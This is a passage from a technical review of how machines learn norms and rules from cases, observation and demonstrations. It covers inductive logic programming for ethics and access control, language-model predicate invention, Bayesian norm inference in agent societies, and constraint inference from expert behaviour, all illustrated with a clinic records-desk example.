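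Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier whose reasoning is hard to read, on six public datasets of 150 to 699 cases. ARIA averaged 91.5% accuracy on held-out cases and the SVM averaged 89.5%. ARIA's lead comes from one dataset, on heart disease, where it scored 79.3% and the SVM scored 57.8%. On the other five, the SVM was ahead by about two points on average. The datasets cover subjects such as tumours, wines and congressional votes, so they test ARIA as a classifier but provide little evidence of how well it learns norms.

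A seventh dataset comes closer, with 200 answers from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people chose whom an autonomous car should spare in an unavoidable accident. ARIA learned a graph that predicted 98.4% of the held-out choices. In one test scenario it favoured two people crossing legally over five crossing illegally, and its explanation cited the legal crossing and the equal number of children on both sides. A variant of ARIA that also allows arguments to support each other reached the same accuracy with a different graph, in which nothing could override a legal crossing. The two graphs would give different answers for some accidents involving children, and the test score is no basis for choosing between them.

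Adding exceptions to a rule also creates a reason to trigger them. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and gives the example of people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly because dog owners could go outside. In another example, a Pac-Man program may eat a ghost only if the ghost is orange and right next to it, so that it can protect itself. Because eating ghosts earns points, the program can score more by seeking out orange ones. At the clinic, a requester who learns about the emergency clause may start describing every request as an emergency. An algorithm that learns only from past cases can't predict this, because people made those requests before they knew the rule.

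### Learning ethical and institutional rules

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson are the best known of several researchers who have applied these methods to ethics. Their system MedEthEx gives advice on medical dilemmas. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, trace it to the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that people have several duties, each binding unless a stronger one outweighs it. MedEthEx takes its duties from Beauchamp and Childress's principles of biomedical ethics. It weights the duties and describes each possible action by how far it satisfies or violates each one. The right action is the one with the largest weighted sum. MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming to learn the relation supersedes(A1, A2), which means that action A1 is preferable to action A2. A related system, EthEl, decides when to remind an elderly patient to take her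 medication, and GenEth applies the approach in other domains.

An invented example from the clinic shows what the numbers do. A patient lies unconscious and a hospital asks for his record, but he once asked the desk to keep it private. Score each duty from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction:

| Action | Confidentiality | Preventing harm | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
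| Release | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Refuse | +1 | −2 | −1 |

With equal weights, releasing the record scores higher. If confidentiality counts three times as much as preventing harm, releasing scores −1 and refusing scores +1, so refusing is preferred. A learned clause can express a rule that a fixed set of weights can't, such as "A1 supersedes A2 if A1 does better on preventing harm by at least three points, whatever the other duties are". With weights, enough small gains on other duties could always make up for a serious harm. A threshold can prevent that, and an ethicist can read the threshold and dispute it.

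Somebody still has to decide whether ignoring the patient's request scores −1 or −2, and in a close case that decision determines the answer. The learner finds how experts trade duties against each other once the duties have been scored, but it can't check the scores.

In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) propose a non-numerical way for a customer-service chatbot to turn its company's vague code of conduct into precise rules. A trainer enters an exchange and marks the reply as ethical or unethical, and an incremental learner called ILED revises its rules after each one. The paper works through six cases. In the first, the chatbot recommends a product, without evidence, as a healthy way to lose weight. The trainer marks this as unethical, and ILED's initial rule is that every answer is unethical. The second case, an acceptable answer with evidence,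 narrows the rule to answers without supporting evidence. After the fourth, an acceptable appeal to emotion that spreads no false belief, ILED also has a rule against spreading false beliefs.

A reader can follow every step, and the learner corrects an absurd rule after a single counterexample. But six invented cases only demonstrate the method, and Dyoub and colleagues left testing it in real conversations for later. The trainer also entered facts such as "this answer spreads a false belief". It is harder to recognise that an answer in a real conversation spreads a false belief than to learn that spreading one is wrong.

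### When software enforces the learned rule

In access-control policy mining, a learned rule can take effect directly. For example, once a clinic loads the rule into its records system, the software uses it to grant or deny access to files, without a clerk who might notice something odd.

Xu and Stoller's miner for access logs works much like Aleph. It takes one logged access as a seed and describes the user, the file and the operation by their attributes. It then generalizes the description, for instance by replacing two particular departments with the condition that the user's and the file's departments match. Once its candidate rules cover the whole log, it merges and simplifies them and keeps the best. It measures a policy's complexity by a weighted count of the elements in its rules, and adds a penalty for permissions that the log does not contain.

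The penalty is needed because every rule in such a policy grants access, so dropping a condition makes the policy shorter and more permissive. But if the penalty were too large, the miner would just list the logged accesses. Suppose the clinic has 50 nurses and 5,000 patients, and the log shows 990 different pairs in which a nurse opened a patient's record. The rule "nurses may open records" would allow 250,000 pairs, but only about 0.4% of them appear in the log. The others may be missing because the clinic forbids them or because nobody needed them.

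Even when a log includes refusals, a rule can have high overall accuracy and still be wrong about every request of one kind. Suppose the log also has ten refusals. The nurses' rule is then right about 990 of 1,000 requests, an accuracy of 99%. But if those ten were the only requests for psychiatric records, the rule is wrong about all of the log's psychiatric requests. An auditor should therefore check accuracy within each kind of record, and treat kinds with few or no requests as unknown.

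A rule that is too broad can also go unnoticed once it is in force. A nurse who can't open a file complains the same day, but the clinic may learn of an excess permission only after somebody has misused it. It therefore makes sense for a miner to penalize excess permissions more than missing ones. FastLAS, a relative of ILASP, allows this. Cropper and Dumančić report that it finds the best rules under a scoring function supplied by the user, and that its developers tried it on real access-control data.

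### Who chose the predicates?

A sceptic could object that a human did most of the task before any learning started, by giving the clinic's table columns for treatment, consent and emergency. These are exactly the ideas the rule needs, so the learner only had to combine them.

Cropper and Dumančić say the field is often criticized for relying on hand-made background knowledge, and they accept that this is a major limitation. A system given too few predicates cannot find the right rule, while too many irrelevant ones enlarge the search and reduce performance. In the ethical systems, the predicates also contain much of the moral judgment, as when the trainer marks an answer as spreading a false belief.

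But the choice of columns still leaves many rules possible. Four yes/no facts allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different rules, and the ten cases eliminate all but 64 of them. The table also included a column for paper forms, and the cases showed that the staff did not care about it. Cases can also reveal that a predicate is missing. If two requests have the same entries in every column but the staff released one and refused the other, then either somebody made a mistake or the decision depended on something the table omits. An auditor can look for such pairs before running any learner, but they will not reveal a predicate that always varied together with a recorded one.

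Predicate invention could reduce the dependence on people. From the relations "mother" and "father" alone, a suitable system can learn "grandparent" by first inventing a relation that amounts to "parent", which it will name something like "inv1". *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such names make a program hard to understand and debug, and proposes using language models to supply better ones. A bad name is a serious defect in a rule that people must follow, because a clerk can't tell what "release if inv1" requires.

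In more recent work, language models invent the predicates as well. *ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine poker hands, disguised as trains so that the models would not recognise the game. The learner, Aleph, began with three basic predicates for looking up cards, suits and ranks. Seven language models suggested new ones, and each model made five attempts at every hand. The figures below give the share of attempts that ended in exactly the correct rule.

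| Method | Correct rules |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone | 0 of 9 hands |
| Language model, no checking | 58% |
| Language model criticises its own predicates | 73% |
| Prolog, a logic programming language, runs the predicates on examples | 80% |

Aleph's score of zero overstates the gap. A rule for recognising a pair must refer to two different cards of equal rank, and Aleph had no way to express "different", though a person could have supplied that in one line. The straight, five cards in sequence, is better evidence, because a model devised predicates for the lowest and highest rank and combined them. When Prolog ran a proposed predicate, the model could see which examples the predicate got wrong, and with this feedback one model's success rate rose from 31% to 93%. The models could also reuse predicates from earlier hands. Without this, the 80% fell to 67%.

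An institution's records are often prose rather than clean facts like the suits and ranks of poker hands. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (Yang, Wu and Yue, 2025) describes a system that learns rules from text. One language model proposes predicates after reading some samples, another criticises them, and a third translates every description into logical facts. A conventional solver then learns the rules. With 100 descriptions and one training label in ten flipped at random, the system averaged 82% to 85% accuracy across two tasks. On the harder task, which involved relations between objects, it reached 77% to 81%, compared with at most 73% for two methods that use language models alone. On the easier task, judging which shoes suit a business occasion, one of those methods did better, with 95% to 98% against about 88%. The researchers had generated all the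 descriptions from logical facts with fixed templates, which ensured that suitable predicates existed. A clerk's free-text notes may not have suitable predicates.

Language models can also propose the clauses. Popper, a recent learner, generates a candidate program, tests it, and uses each failure to exclude other programs. For example, if a program covers a refusal, Popper excludes every more general program, because those would cover it too. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) replaces Popper's generator with a language model and keeps the test in Prolog. The system solved all 30 standard problems with each of three models (GPT 5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), usually at the first attempt. Popper also solved all 30 and was several times faster. None of the problems contained mislabeled cases.

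The models sometimes used conditions that the language bias had not declared, such as "is not equal to". This helped them find shorter programs, but anyone enforcing the result can no longer tell from the declaration which rules the system could have found. The system also tries to shorten a program once it fits the examples. In one problem without negative examples, GPT 5.4 Pro shortened a correct rule into an incorrect one that still passed every test. The same mistake could happen with an access log that contains no refusals.

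Benterki and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on the predicates' names by replacing every name with a label such as p1 and rerunning all 30 problems. The models still solved all of them, but needed about two to two and a half rounds on average instead of one and a half, so the names helped but weren't essential.

On the clinic's original eight cases, column names might matter much more. A language model given the names "consents" and "paper form" may well favour a rule based on consent, because it was trained on a lot of text about medical records. Like the auditor's experience of other clinics, that training helps here but would mislead at a clinic that requires the paper form. An auditor can run the learner once with the real column names and once with the names replaced by p1 to p4. If the two runs produce different rules, the names have influenced the result, and she needs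 another case from the desk before she relies on either rule.

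## Inferring norms by watching a group

Researchers on multi-agent systems have studied how a software agent can infer norms when it enters a society whose members already know them. The agent has to work out the norms from what the members do and how they react to one another. A new clerk at the records desk would normally face the same task. She would see colleagues open files, print and post things, and occasionally hear a supervisor tell somebody off, but she would not get a list of cases marked "allowed" and "forbidden".

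### Common, required and personal

The simplest method is to count what members of the group do. If most do A rather than B in some situation, the observer concludes that A is the norm. But a norm concerns what people expect of one another, and a behavior can be common without being expected, or expected even though most people don't do it.

| | Most clerks do it | Few clerks do it |
|---|---|---|
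| Required | Write each release in the logbook | Report their own mistakes to the manager |
| Not required | Have tea at eleven | Answer the telephone standing up |

A newcomer who only counted would conclude that tea at eleven is compulsory and that reporting mistakes is optional.

Reactions help an observer tell a norm from a convention, because nobody scolds a colleague for missing tea. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2013) treats sanctions as what distinguishes the two. But a reaction can also express one person's taste. A clerk who hates crumbs may snap at anyone who eats near the files, while the other clerks don't care. The paper therefore separates p-norms, an individual's own standards, from g-norms, which an observer attributes to the group.

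In their review, Alcaraz and colleagues call this distinction underdeveloped. Counting works acceptably in a large population with dominant norms, but it fails when subgroups have different norms. It also fails when there are few people to watch, because one person's habit can then make up much of the evidence, such as a third at a desk with three clerks.

### Working back from a sanction

Savarimuthu and colleagues built a simulated park in which agents walk about, eat and sometimes drop litter. A few agents shout or shake their heads at litterers. An observer can recognise a shout as a sanction, which the researchers assume and admit is a hard problem in itself, but it does not know what the shout was for. It proceeds as follows:

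1. Record what the agents nearby do.
2. After each sanction, extract the last few events before it, here three.
3. Count the share of these episodes that contain each event, and each sequence of events.
4. Keep everything above a chosen threshold as a candidate norm.
5. Ask another agent whether the candidate really is a norm.

In one worked example, the observer has ten episodes that ended in a sanction.

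| Event or sequence | Share of the ten episodes |
|---|---|
| eat | 100% |
| litter | 100% |
| eat, then litter | 100% |
| litter, then eat | 50% |
| move | 40% |

Eating is as strong a candidate as littering, because the agents in these episodes ate before they littered. The count includes only episodes that ended in a sanction, so even a threshold of 100% doesn't remove eating. If a thousand visitors ate and then used the bin without anyone objecting, that would be excellent evidence that eating is allowed, but the count would leave out all of those visits.

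The observer therefore depends on asking other agents about its candidate norms. It might ask a neighbour whether the park prohibits eating, hear "no", and then ask about littering. Savarimuthu and colleagues argue against asking for all the norms on arrival because the full list could be long and mostly irrelevant, and because an agent that already has candidates is harder to mislead, although a neighbour could still lie about any one of them.

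They tested the method on 100 agents, of which 50 never littered, 46 did, and four never littered and punished those who did. When agents could ask only the four punishers about the norm, the whole society had identified it by round 91. When they could ask anyone who had already learned it, this took only seven rounds. But the society had no norm against littering at the start, and the four punishers were acting on their own standards. The agents' questions spread the norm as well as checking it, until everyone believed in it. At the clinic, a newcomer who checks her guess with another recent arrival may likewise learn only what one supervisor dislikes.

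Inferring obligations requires a different search, because the sanction follows an action that someone failed to take, such as tipping at a restaurant. Norms can also change, so Savarimuthu and colleagues have their agents drop a norm once they stop seeing sanctions for it. But sanctions may stop because the enforcers have left or because everyone now complies. In the second case, the agent forgets a norm that is still in force and may then relearn it by being punished.

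### Comparing what people do with what they could have done

When people mostly comply with norms, their ordinary behaviour is the better evidence, provided the observer knows what else they could have done. Oren and Meneguzzi assume the observer has a library of plans that breaks each goal into tasks and each task into smaller steps, so it can look up every way of reaching a goal.

Suppose the clinic's clerks can deliver a record over the counter, by post or by email. Every delivery starts at the filing cabinet, but a clerk can deliver a record without writing in the logbook. The observer starts with a list of every possible obligation, and deletes one whenever a clerk delivers a record without taking that step. It also lists a prohibition on each step that a clerk could have taken by another route but didn't, and deletes it once anyone takes that step. After fifty logged deliveries, thirty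 by post and twenty over the counter, the list contains two obligations (open the cabinet, write in the logbook) and one prohibition (email).

Only the logbook entry is clearly a norm. Clerks open the cabinet because they have no other way to get a file, and they may avoid email because it is slow. An observer could mistake the first for an obligation and the second for a prohibition. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge both kinds of error and add a third. If the only two corridors to a room are off limits, nobody ever enters the room, and the observer concludes that the room itself is forbidden. They consider this harmless in practice, since a compliant agent can't get there anyway, though it would matter if someone built a new door.

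In the basic method, a single breach also removes a norm permanently, so one unlogged release would delete the logbook obligation. A second version counts the evidence for and against each norm and keeps the norms whose ratio exceeds a threshold. This works for prohibitions. For obligations, the published procedure counts only evidence in favour, adding to it whenever somebody takes a step, so the list of supposed obligations grows with the data. Oren and Meneguzzi mention this growth and suggest that some of the extra entries may be informal conventions. Neither version can express a duty that arises only from a breach, such as telling a patient that her record went to the wrong address.

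Their paper contains no full evaluation, but it mentions unpublished work on a simulated road network. In that work, the observer found the norms when every driver complied, but it also inferred many false obligations when it had seen only a few journeys.

### Weighing each norm against no norm

Cranefield and colleagues combine both kinds of evidence. For each candidate norm, their observer keeps the odds that the norm exists, compared with the hypothesis that there are no norms at all. After each observation it multiplies those odds by

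(probability of the observation if the norm exists) / (probability of the observation if there is no norm).

They use odds because several norms can hold at once, so the candidates' probabilities need not add up to 1. Their language has six forms of norm, all about movement through a network of places.

| Norm | Meaning | When a breach occurs |
|---|---|---|
| eventually(n) | the path must include n | at the end, if it never did |
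| never(n) | the path must not include n | at each visit to n |
| next(c, n) | n must come straight after c | at the step after c, if it is not n |
| not next(c, n) | n must not come straight after c | at the step after c, if it is n |
| eventually(c, n) | n must come at some point after c | at the end, if it did not |
| never(c, n) | n must not come at any point after c | at each later visit to n |

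If each step of a clerk's work counts as a place, eventually(print, logbook) means she must write in the logbook at some point after printing a record.

To use sanctions, the observer needs three probabilities. One is p_pun, the chance that a rebuke occurs for reasons unrelated to any norm, such as spite. The others are p_obs, the chance that somebody notices a breach, and p_sanc, the chance that whoever notices it reacts. The probability of what the observer sees at each step is then:

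| | Rebuke | No rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| Step breaks the norm | p_pun + (1 − p_pun) · p_obs · p_sanc | (1 − p_pun) · (1 − p_obs · p_sanc) |
| Step does not break the norm | p_pun | 1 − p_pun |

Cranefield and colleagues set p_pun to 0.01 and the other two probabilities to 0.99. If the norm exists, a step that breaks it draws a rebuke with probability 0.98. If there is no norm, a rebuke has probability 0.01. Counting the sanction term alone, a rebuked breach multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 98, and a breach without a rebuke multiplies them by 0.0197/0.99, or about 0.02. Steps that comply with the norm leave the odds unchanged.

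Suppose the new clerk hears a supervisor reprimand a colleague for reading a test result over the telephone. The odds of two possible norms, "never use the telephone" and "never read out test results", both rise from their starting value of 0.5 to about 49. The next day somebody telephones a surgery about an appointment, and nobody objects. The odds of the telephone norm fall back to about 1, while the odds of the test-results norm stay at about 49. Sequence mining does not use evidence like this unpunished call.

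These large factors depend on the assumption that almost every breach is rebuked. If only one in ten were, a rebuked breach would multiply the odds by about 11 and an unrebuked one by 0.9, so it would take about 23 unrebuked breaches to cancel a single rebuke.

A second term uses knowledge of people's plans. In the model, a person complies with a norm with probability p_comp, and then picks at random among the plans that obey it. Otherwise the person picks at random among all plans. Suppose a traveller can reach Paris by four equally good routes, two of them through London, and p_comp is 0.99. If there is a norm against going through London, the probability of taking a particular route that avoids it is 0.99 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 1/4, or about 0.50. If there is no norm, the probability is 0.25. Each observed trip that avoids London therefore roughly doubles the odds that the norm exists, and ten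 such trips multiply the odds by almost a thousand.

A trip through London, by contrast, multiplies the odds by 0.01. If a rebuke follows, the sanction term multiplies them by 98, so overall they barely change. The norm explains the rebuke very well, but hardly anyone would be expected to make the trip if the norm existed. If the observer assumes 70% compliance instead, the same rebuked trip multiplies the odds by about 29. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the routes people avoid when the group is very law-abiding, and more from rebukes when it is less orderly.

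### How the methods compared

Cranefield and colleagues tested all three approaches on a random network of 35 places and repeated each experiment 50 times. An agent watched other agents' journeys and then planned its own according to the norms it had inferred. Precision is the share of its journeys that complied with the real norms. Recall is the share of compliant journeys that it still allowed itself, so an agent that forbade itself everything would have a recall of zero. The results after 20 observations were:

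| Chance that a journey ignores the norms | Bayesian: precision / recall | Sequence mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The Bayesian agent did far better than its rivals, but it still broke a norm on about a third of its journeys. After one observation in the 1% condition, its precision was already 63%, but its recall was only 43%. It used the other 19 observations mostly to learn which routes were permitted. It had started by cautiously obeying the 18 candidate norms with the highest odds, even those less likely than "no norm".

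Cranefield and colleagues attribute the rivals' failure to inferring too many norms, which left their agents with almost no journey they considered legal. That explanation fits plan recognition, which inferred 27 norms on average in the 1% condition, but sequence mining inferred only eight. Those eight probably included prohibitions on very common steps, like eating in the park, and one such prohibition can block many journeys. Sequence mining's precision averaged 45% and varied as much between runs as that average allows, so in most runs either all of its journeys complied or none did.

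The comparison favours the Bayesian method in two ways. First, the real norms were written in that method's own six forms, which the other methods may be unable to express. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the comparison valid because they scored behaviour and did not require the agent to find the exact norms. Second, the simulated travellers chose their routes by the same procedure that the Bayesian calculation assumes. Clerks at a real desk have favourite routes, and an observer who assumes that they choose at random will mistake some of those preferences for norms.

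### Searching for norms with exceptions

With six fixed forms, the observer can list every candidate norm in advance, but none of the forms allows an exception. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar, a set of rules for building norms out of parts. Each rule has a probability. The grammar can produce an obligation or a prohibition, with or without a permission that overrides it, and an obligation can contain a chain of conditions of any length. The grammar can therefore produce infinitely many norms, and each extra part lowers a norm's prior probability.

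Nobody can score every norm on an infinite list, so the method explores the list by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a kind of guided random walk. It starts with a random norm, picks a part of it and generates a replacement for that part from the grammar. The walk moves to the new norm if it scores well enough on a combination of its prior and its fit to the observations. The walk sometimes moves to a norm that scores worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. In the long run, the share of time the walk spends at each norm approximates that norm's probability given the observations.

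Cranefield and Dhiman tested the method on a simulated robot arm that clears coloured blocks from part of a table, under a norm that restricts the order in which it moves them or where it puts them down. They report that the method correctly identified the norm behind the robot's behaviour. A norm about blocks that the robot never handles explains the observations exactly as well as assuming no norm, so the walk could spend many steps on irrelevant norms. Cranefield and Dhiman therefore reduce the weight of any norm that explains the observations no better than "no norm".

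A grammar of this kind could produce "never release a record without consent, except in an emergency", but its author would first have to add terms for consent and emergency. The observer in the test also knew in advance, or had accurately estimated, how often the robot broke the norm. A new clerk would not know this about her colleagues.

### Assuming that everyone follows the same norms

The network models treat each journey separately. In a real group people act at the same time, pursue their own interests and change a world that they share. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan model this situation. In a Markov game, the world is in some state at each step, every agent chooses an action, the state changes, and each agent receives a reward. Their norm-augmented version adds three things:

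- norms, each of which is a yes/no test of whether an agent's history contains a breach;
- each agent's beliefs about which norms nearly everyone complies with;
- a cost that an agent bears for breaking a norm.

An agent then tries to maximize its reward minus the expected penalty for breaking norms, with each norm's penalty weighted by how strongly the agent believes the norm exists.

To learn a group's norms, an agent assumes that all the others follow one common set and know it with certainty. This is often false, since some of the others may be newcomers too, but it lets the learner pool its observations of the whole group without working out what each member believes. The learner finds evidence of norms when others act against their own interests. For example, an agent that walks past ripe apples in somebody else's plot gives up a reward, and a norm against taking them would explain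 why.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan considered 68 possible norms. These can form 2^68, or about 3 × 10^20, different sets, far too many to compare. Their agents therefore approximate by updating their belief in each norm as though it were the only one in force.

In the experiments, agents gathered apples near a river that gradually became polluted, which slowed the apples' regrowth. Three experienced agents followed five norms, one of which required cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted, and another required farmers to pay the cleaners in apples. A newcomer learned most of the norms after watching for 300 steps, whereas systems that learn by trial and error have needed millions. However, its average confidence that farmers had a duty to pay was only 0.4 by the end. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude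 that the duty didn't exist.

The newcomer also believed in many norms that nobody followed. Its recall, the share of real norms that it accepted with at least 95% confidence, rose from 25% a quarter of the way through to 83% at the end. Over the same period, its precision, the share of accepted norms that were real, fell from 47% to 32%. By the end, it had accepted roughly four real norms and nine false ones. Some of the false norms came from coincidence. For example, the cleaners rarely let the river become more than 55% dirty, so the newcomer rarely saw anyone move about when it was that dirty and inferred a norm against doing so. Other false norms were near-duplicates of real ones, with a slightly different pollution threshold. A full Bayesian calculation would largely drop a duplicate once the real norm had explained the behaviour, but an agent that considers each norm separately can't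 do this.

### What happens when members leave

A group can keep its norms only if newcomers learn them before the experienced members are gone. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this with six agents, two in each of three roles. Three of the agents knew the norms at the start. Each agent had a limited lifespan, and when it died, a newcomer with little belief in any norm replaced it.

A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, while the obligations died out even when agents lived for 600. One reason is that a newcomer could learn the prohibition from five other agents, but could learn a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner. Another reason, specific to the simulation, is that agents chose at random every ten steps which uncertain norms to follow, so a cleaner could give up on the way to the river. The others then saw fewer completed duties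 and came to doubt the obligation. The forgetting may therefore be milder in groups whose members finish the duties they start. But a small clinic with only one person in each role would probably still lose its unwritten duties before its unwritten prohibitions.

Learners who assume that norms are shared can also create new ones. Three learners who started without any norms agreed on a stable set because each took the others' experiments as evidence. Many of the resulting norms served no purpose. Alcaraz and colleagues describe a related risk for methods based on counting. If many newcomers learn in the same way, they may settle on one another's early behaviour and then be slow to notice that the group's norms have changed.

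### Norms in field data

Most of these results come from simulations in which the researchers chose the norms. In *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020) applied the Bayesian method to real events from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. They linked related events between governments from June 2018 to June 2019 into 513,906 sequences, each involving two countries. The events fell into 20 types, such as consulting, giving aid and threatening, which allowed 1,640 candidate norms. Nobody has a plan library for diplomacy, so the "no norm" hypothesis was a statistical model that predicts each event from the ones before it.

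The data favoured 173 of the candidates over "no norm". An obligation to consult the other country had the highest odds, although governments fulfilled it in only 22.5% of the sequences. An obligation to consult a country that has consulted you ranked second and was fulfilled in 49.7%. The method estimates a separate compliance rate for each norm from the data, so a norm that is usually ignored can still rank first if it improves the predictions. The top norm's log odds were large, at about 75,000, but if those are natural logarithms, the norm made the average sequence only about 16% more probable.

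Murali and colleagues checked the top norm by generating 58 artificial datasets from the model without norms. Adding the norm improved the fit to the real data but not to any of the artificial datasets. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but it doesn't show that governments feel obliged to consult. Some kinds of dealings may simply involve consultation. A model that sorts sequences by whether they contain a consultation could then fit better even if nobody was expected to consult.

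Murali and colleagues discuss this difference between normal and normative behaviour. They argue that sanctions followed some breaches of every norm they found, which is a reason to take the norms seriously, and they call for social scientists to check the results. But the evidence from sanctions is thin. The method counted about 1% of failures to consult as sanctioned. If a sequence contained no consultation, the method treated any expression of disapproval in it as a possible sanction for that failure, even if the quarrel was about something else.

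Software projects leave better records, because their members often state what they expect. Alcaraz and colleagues describe studies that search the archives of open-source projects for norms, including one on breaches of coding conventions. Another study produced Norms Miner, a tool that extracts norms from discussions in bug reports with a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.73. Murali and colleagues point out that such studies can search for phrases like "must not", which news events lack. This approach finds norms that people write down, but a project's members may also follow norms they never mention.

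Much of this evidence is text, and language models could make it easier to use. Alcaraz and colleagues, whose review covers work up to 2024, found only two studies of norm mining that used language models. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could judge whether an act complies with a norm stated in ordinary words, or could supply the initial odds for each norm. Either use would reduce the need for a fixed list of 68 or 1,640 candidate norms. But initial odds from a language model would reflect its expectations about clinics. If those odds favoured a consent rule that this desk didn't have, the observer would need to see many releases without consent, and no rebukes, before it rejected the rule.

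## Inferring constraints from expert demonstrations

If an observer knows an expert's goal, actions that would help achieve it but that the expert never takes are evidence of what the rules forbid. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent receives more reward the sooner it reaches a goal, and the quickest route crosses a lower bridge. The expert takes the upper bridge because there is a lion on the lower one. A learner whose simulator contains no lion can still infer from the detour that it should avoid the lower bridge.

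Cranefield and colleagues' observer assumes a person is equally likely to choose any suitable plan. The methods in this section instead weight each option by how well it serves the expert's goal, so avoiding a shortcut is much stronger evidence of a constraint than avoiding a detour.

### Maximum-likelihood constraint inference

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a model of how the expert would behave without the unknown constraints. A trajectory ξ is a sequence of states and actions, and its reward R(ξ) measures how well it serves the goal, for example as minus the distance walked. The model gives each trajectory the probability

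P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^R over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. One extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The expert therefore usually chooses well but sometimes takes a mediocre route. Researchers call this a maximum-entropy model because it assumes as little as possible about the expert beyond this pursuit of reward.

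Adding a constraint changes the model in two ways. Trajectories that break the constraint get probability zero, and the remaining probabilities are scaled up until they add up to 1 again. If the forbidden trajectories had a total probability of p, each remaining one becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely. Suppose the unconstrained model puts 30% of its probability on paths through a certain cell of a grid, and none of 20 demonstrations enters that cell. Forbidding the cell multiplies the likelihood of the demonstrations by

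(1/0.7)^20 ≈ 1,250.

If even one demonstration enters the cell, the likelihood falls to zero, so a single lapse by the expert hides the constraint completely.

As with the size principle, the evidence favours whichever rule permits the least. Scobee and Sastry point out that a learner free to forbid any set of state-action pairs would forbid everything the expert did not do. They therefore let it consider only simple constraints, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature of the environment, and add them one at a time:

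1. For each candidate, compute the probability that a trajectory in the current model would break it.
2. Discard any candidate that a demonstration breaks.
3. Add the candidate that removes the most probability, and update the model.
4. Stop when the next addition would barely improve the match between the model and the demonstrations.

This greedy procedure can miss the best combination, but it always removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

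Scobee and Sastry tested their method on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. The method found constraints of all three kinds but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Because the goal was to the right, the demonstrations would hardly ever have included that move even if it had been allowed. Missing the ban does no harm to a learner with the same goal, but it could matter to one that has to go left. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lenient stopping rule, the model fitted the demonstrations closely, but many of its constraints were false.

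In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor that the researchers had divided into one-foot squares. The method located the obstacle but also marked three free squares as blocked.

### Rules about the order of events

A ban on a place or an action can't express a rule that depends on what happened earlier. Suppose patients at the clinic can withdraw their consent. The desk may then release a record only if the patient has consented and has not withdrawn consent since. Temporal logic can express this with operators such as these:

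- H p: p has held at every step so far;
- P p: p has held at least once;
- p S q: p has held ever since q last held.

The clinic's rule becomes H(release → (not withdrawn S consented)).

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, recovered a rule of almost the same form. A robot on a grid already knows that it must reach a yellow recharging tile without touching lava. It doesn't know that after stepping in water (blue) it must cross a drying tile (brown) before it recharges. From five demonstrations, the method picked exactly the right formula out of 930 candidates in about 95 seconds:

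H((yellow and P blue) → (not blue S brown)).

The method scores a formula by comparing how often the demonstrations satisfy it with how often random actions would. If all 20 of 20 demonstrations satisfy a formula that random behaviour would satisfy 70% of the time, the factor in its favour is (1/0.7)^20, or about 1,250. If only 18 satisfy it, the factor drops to about 10, so a rule can still score well despite occasional lapses. The method can also be used without knowing the expert's goal. But almost any purposeful behaviour differs from random behaviour, so formulas that describe the expert's goals can score as highly as those that describe rules. In the experiment, the researchers dealt with this by adding the known task to every candidate formula.

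One could instead express the whole task as a numerical reward, with a penalty for touching lava. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues learned such a reward for the simpler task without water, and it worked on the original map. When they removed one recharging tile, the path with the highest reward went through the lava. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly warns that a reward that incorporates the constraints may not carry over to new conditions.

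Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, score a formula by how many steps must be deleted from a demonstration to make it comply, compared with random behaviour, and they prefer shorter formulas. In one test, an agent tried to stay in a good state, but each attempt had only a 1% chance of success. When the score depended on what actually happened, the search found the rule "always be in the good state" in only 2 of 20 runs and settled on a formula that nothing can satisfy in the other 18. When the score depended on the agent's choice of actions, the search found the right rule in all 20. Similarly, a log of only completed calls at the clinic would hide a clerk's duty to ring back a practice whose line is always engaged.

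In another test, a robot's rule was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. The search never returned that formula, and a run took about nine hours with the action-based score. Every run instead produced "the room is always clean" and "the room always eventually becomes clean". Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that these may describe the behaviour better, since they are shorter and lead to the same actions. But if the robot later gets a mop, only the learned rules would allow it to use the mop.

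### Constraints that nobody can read

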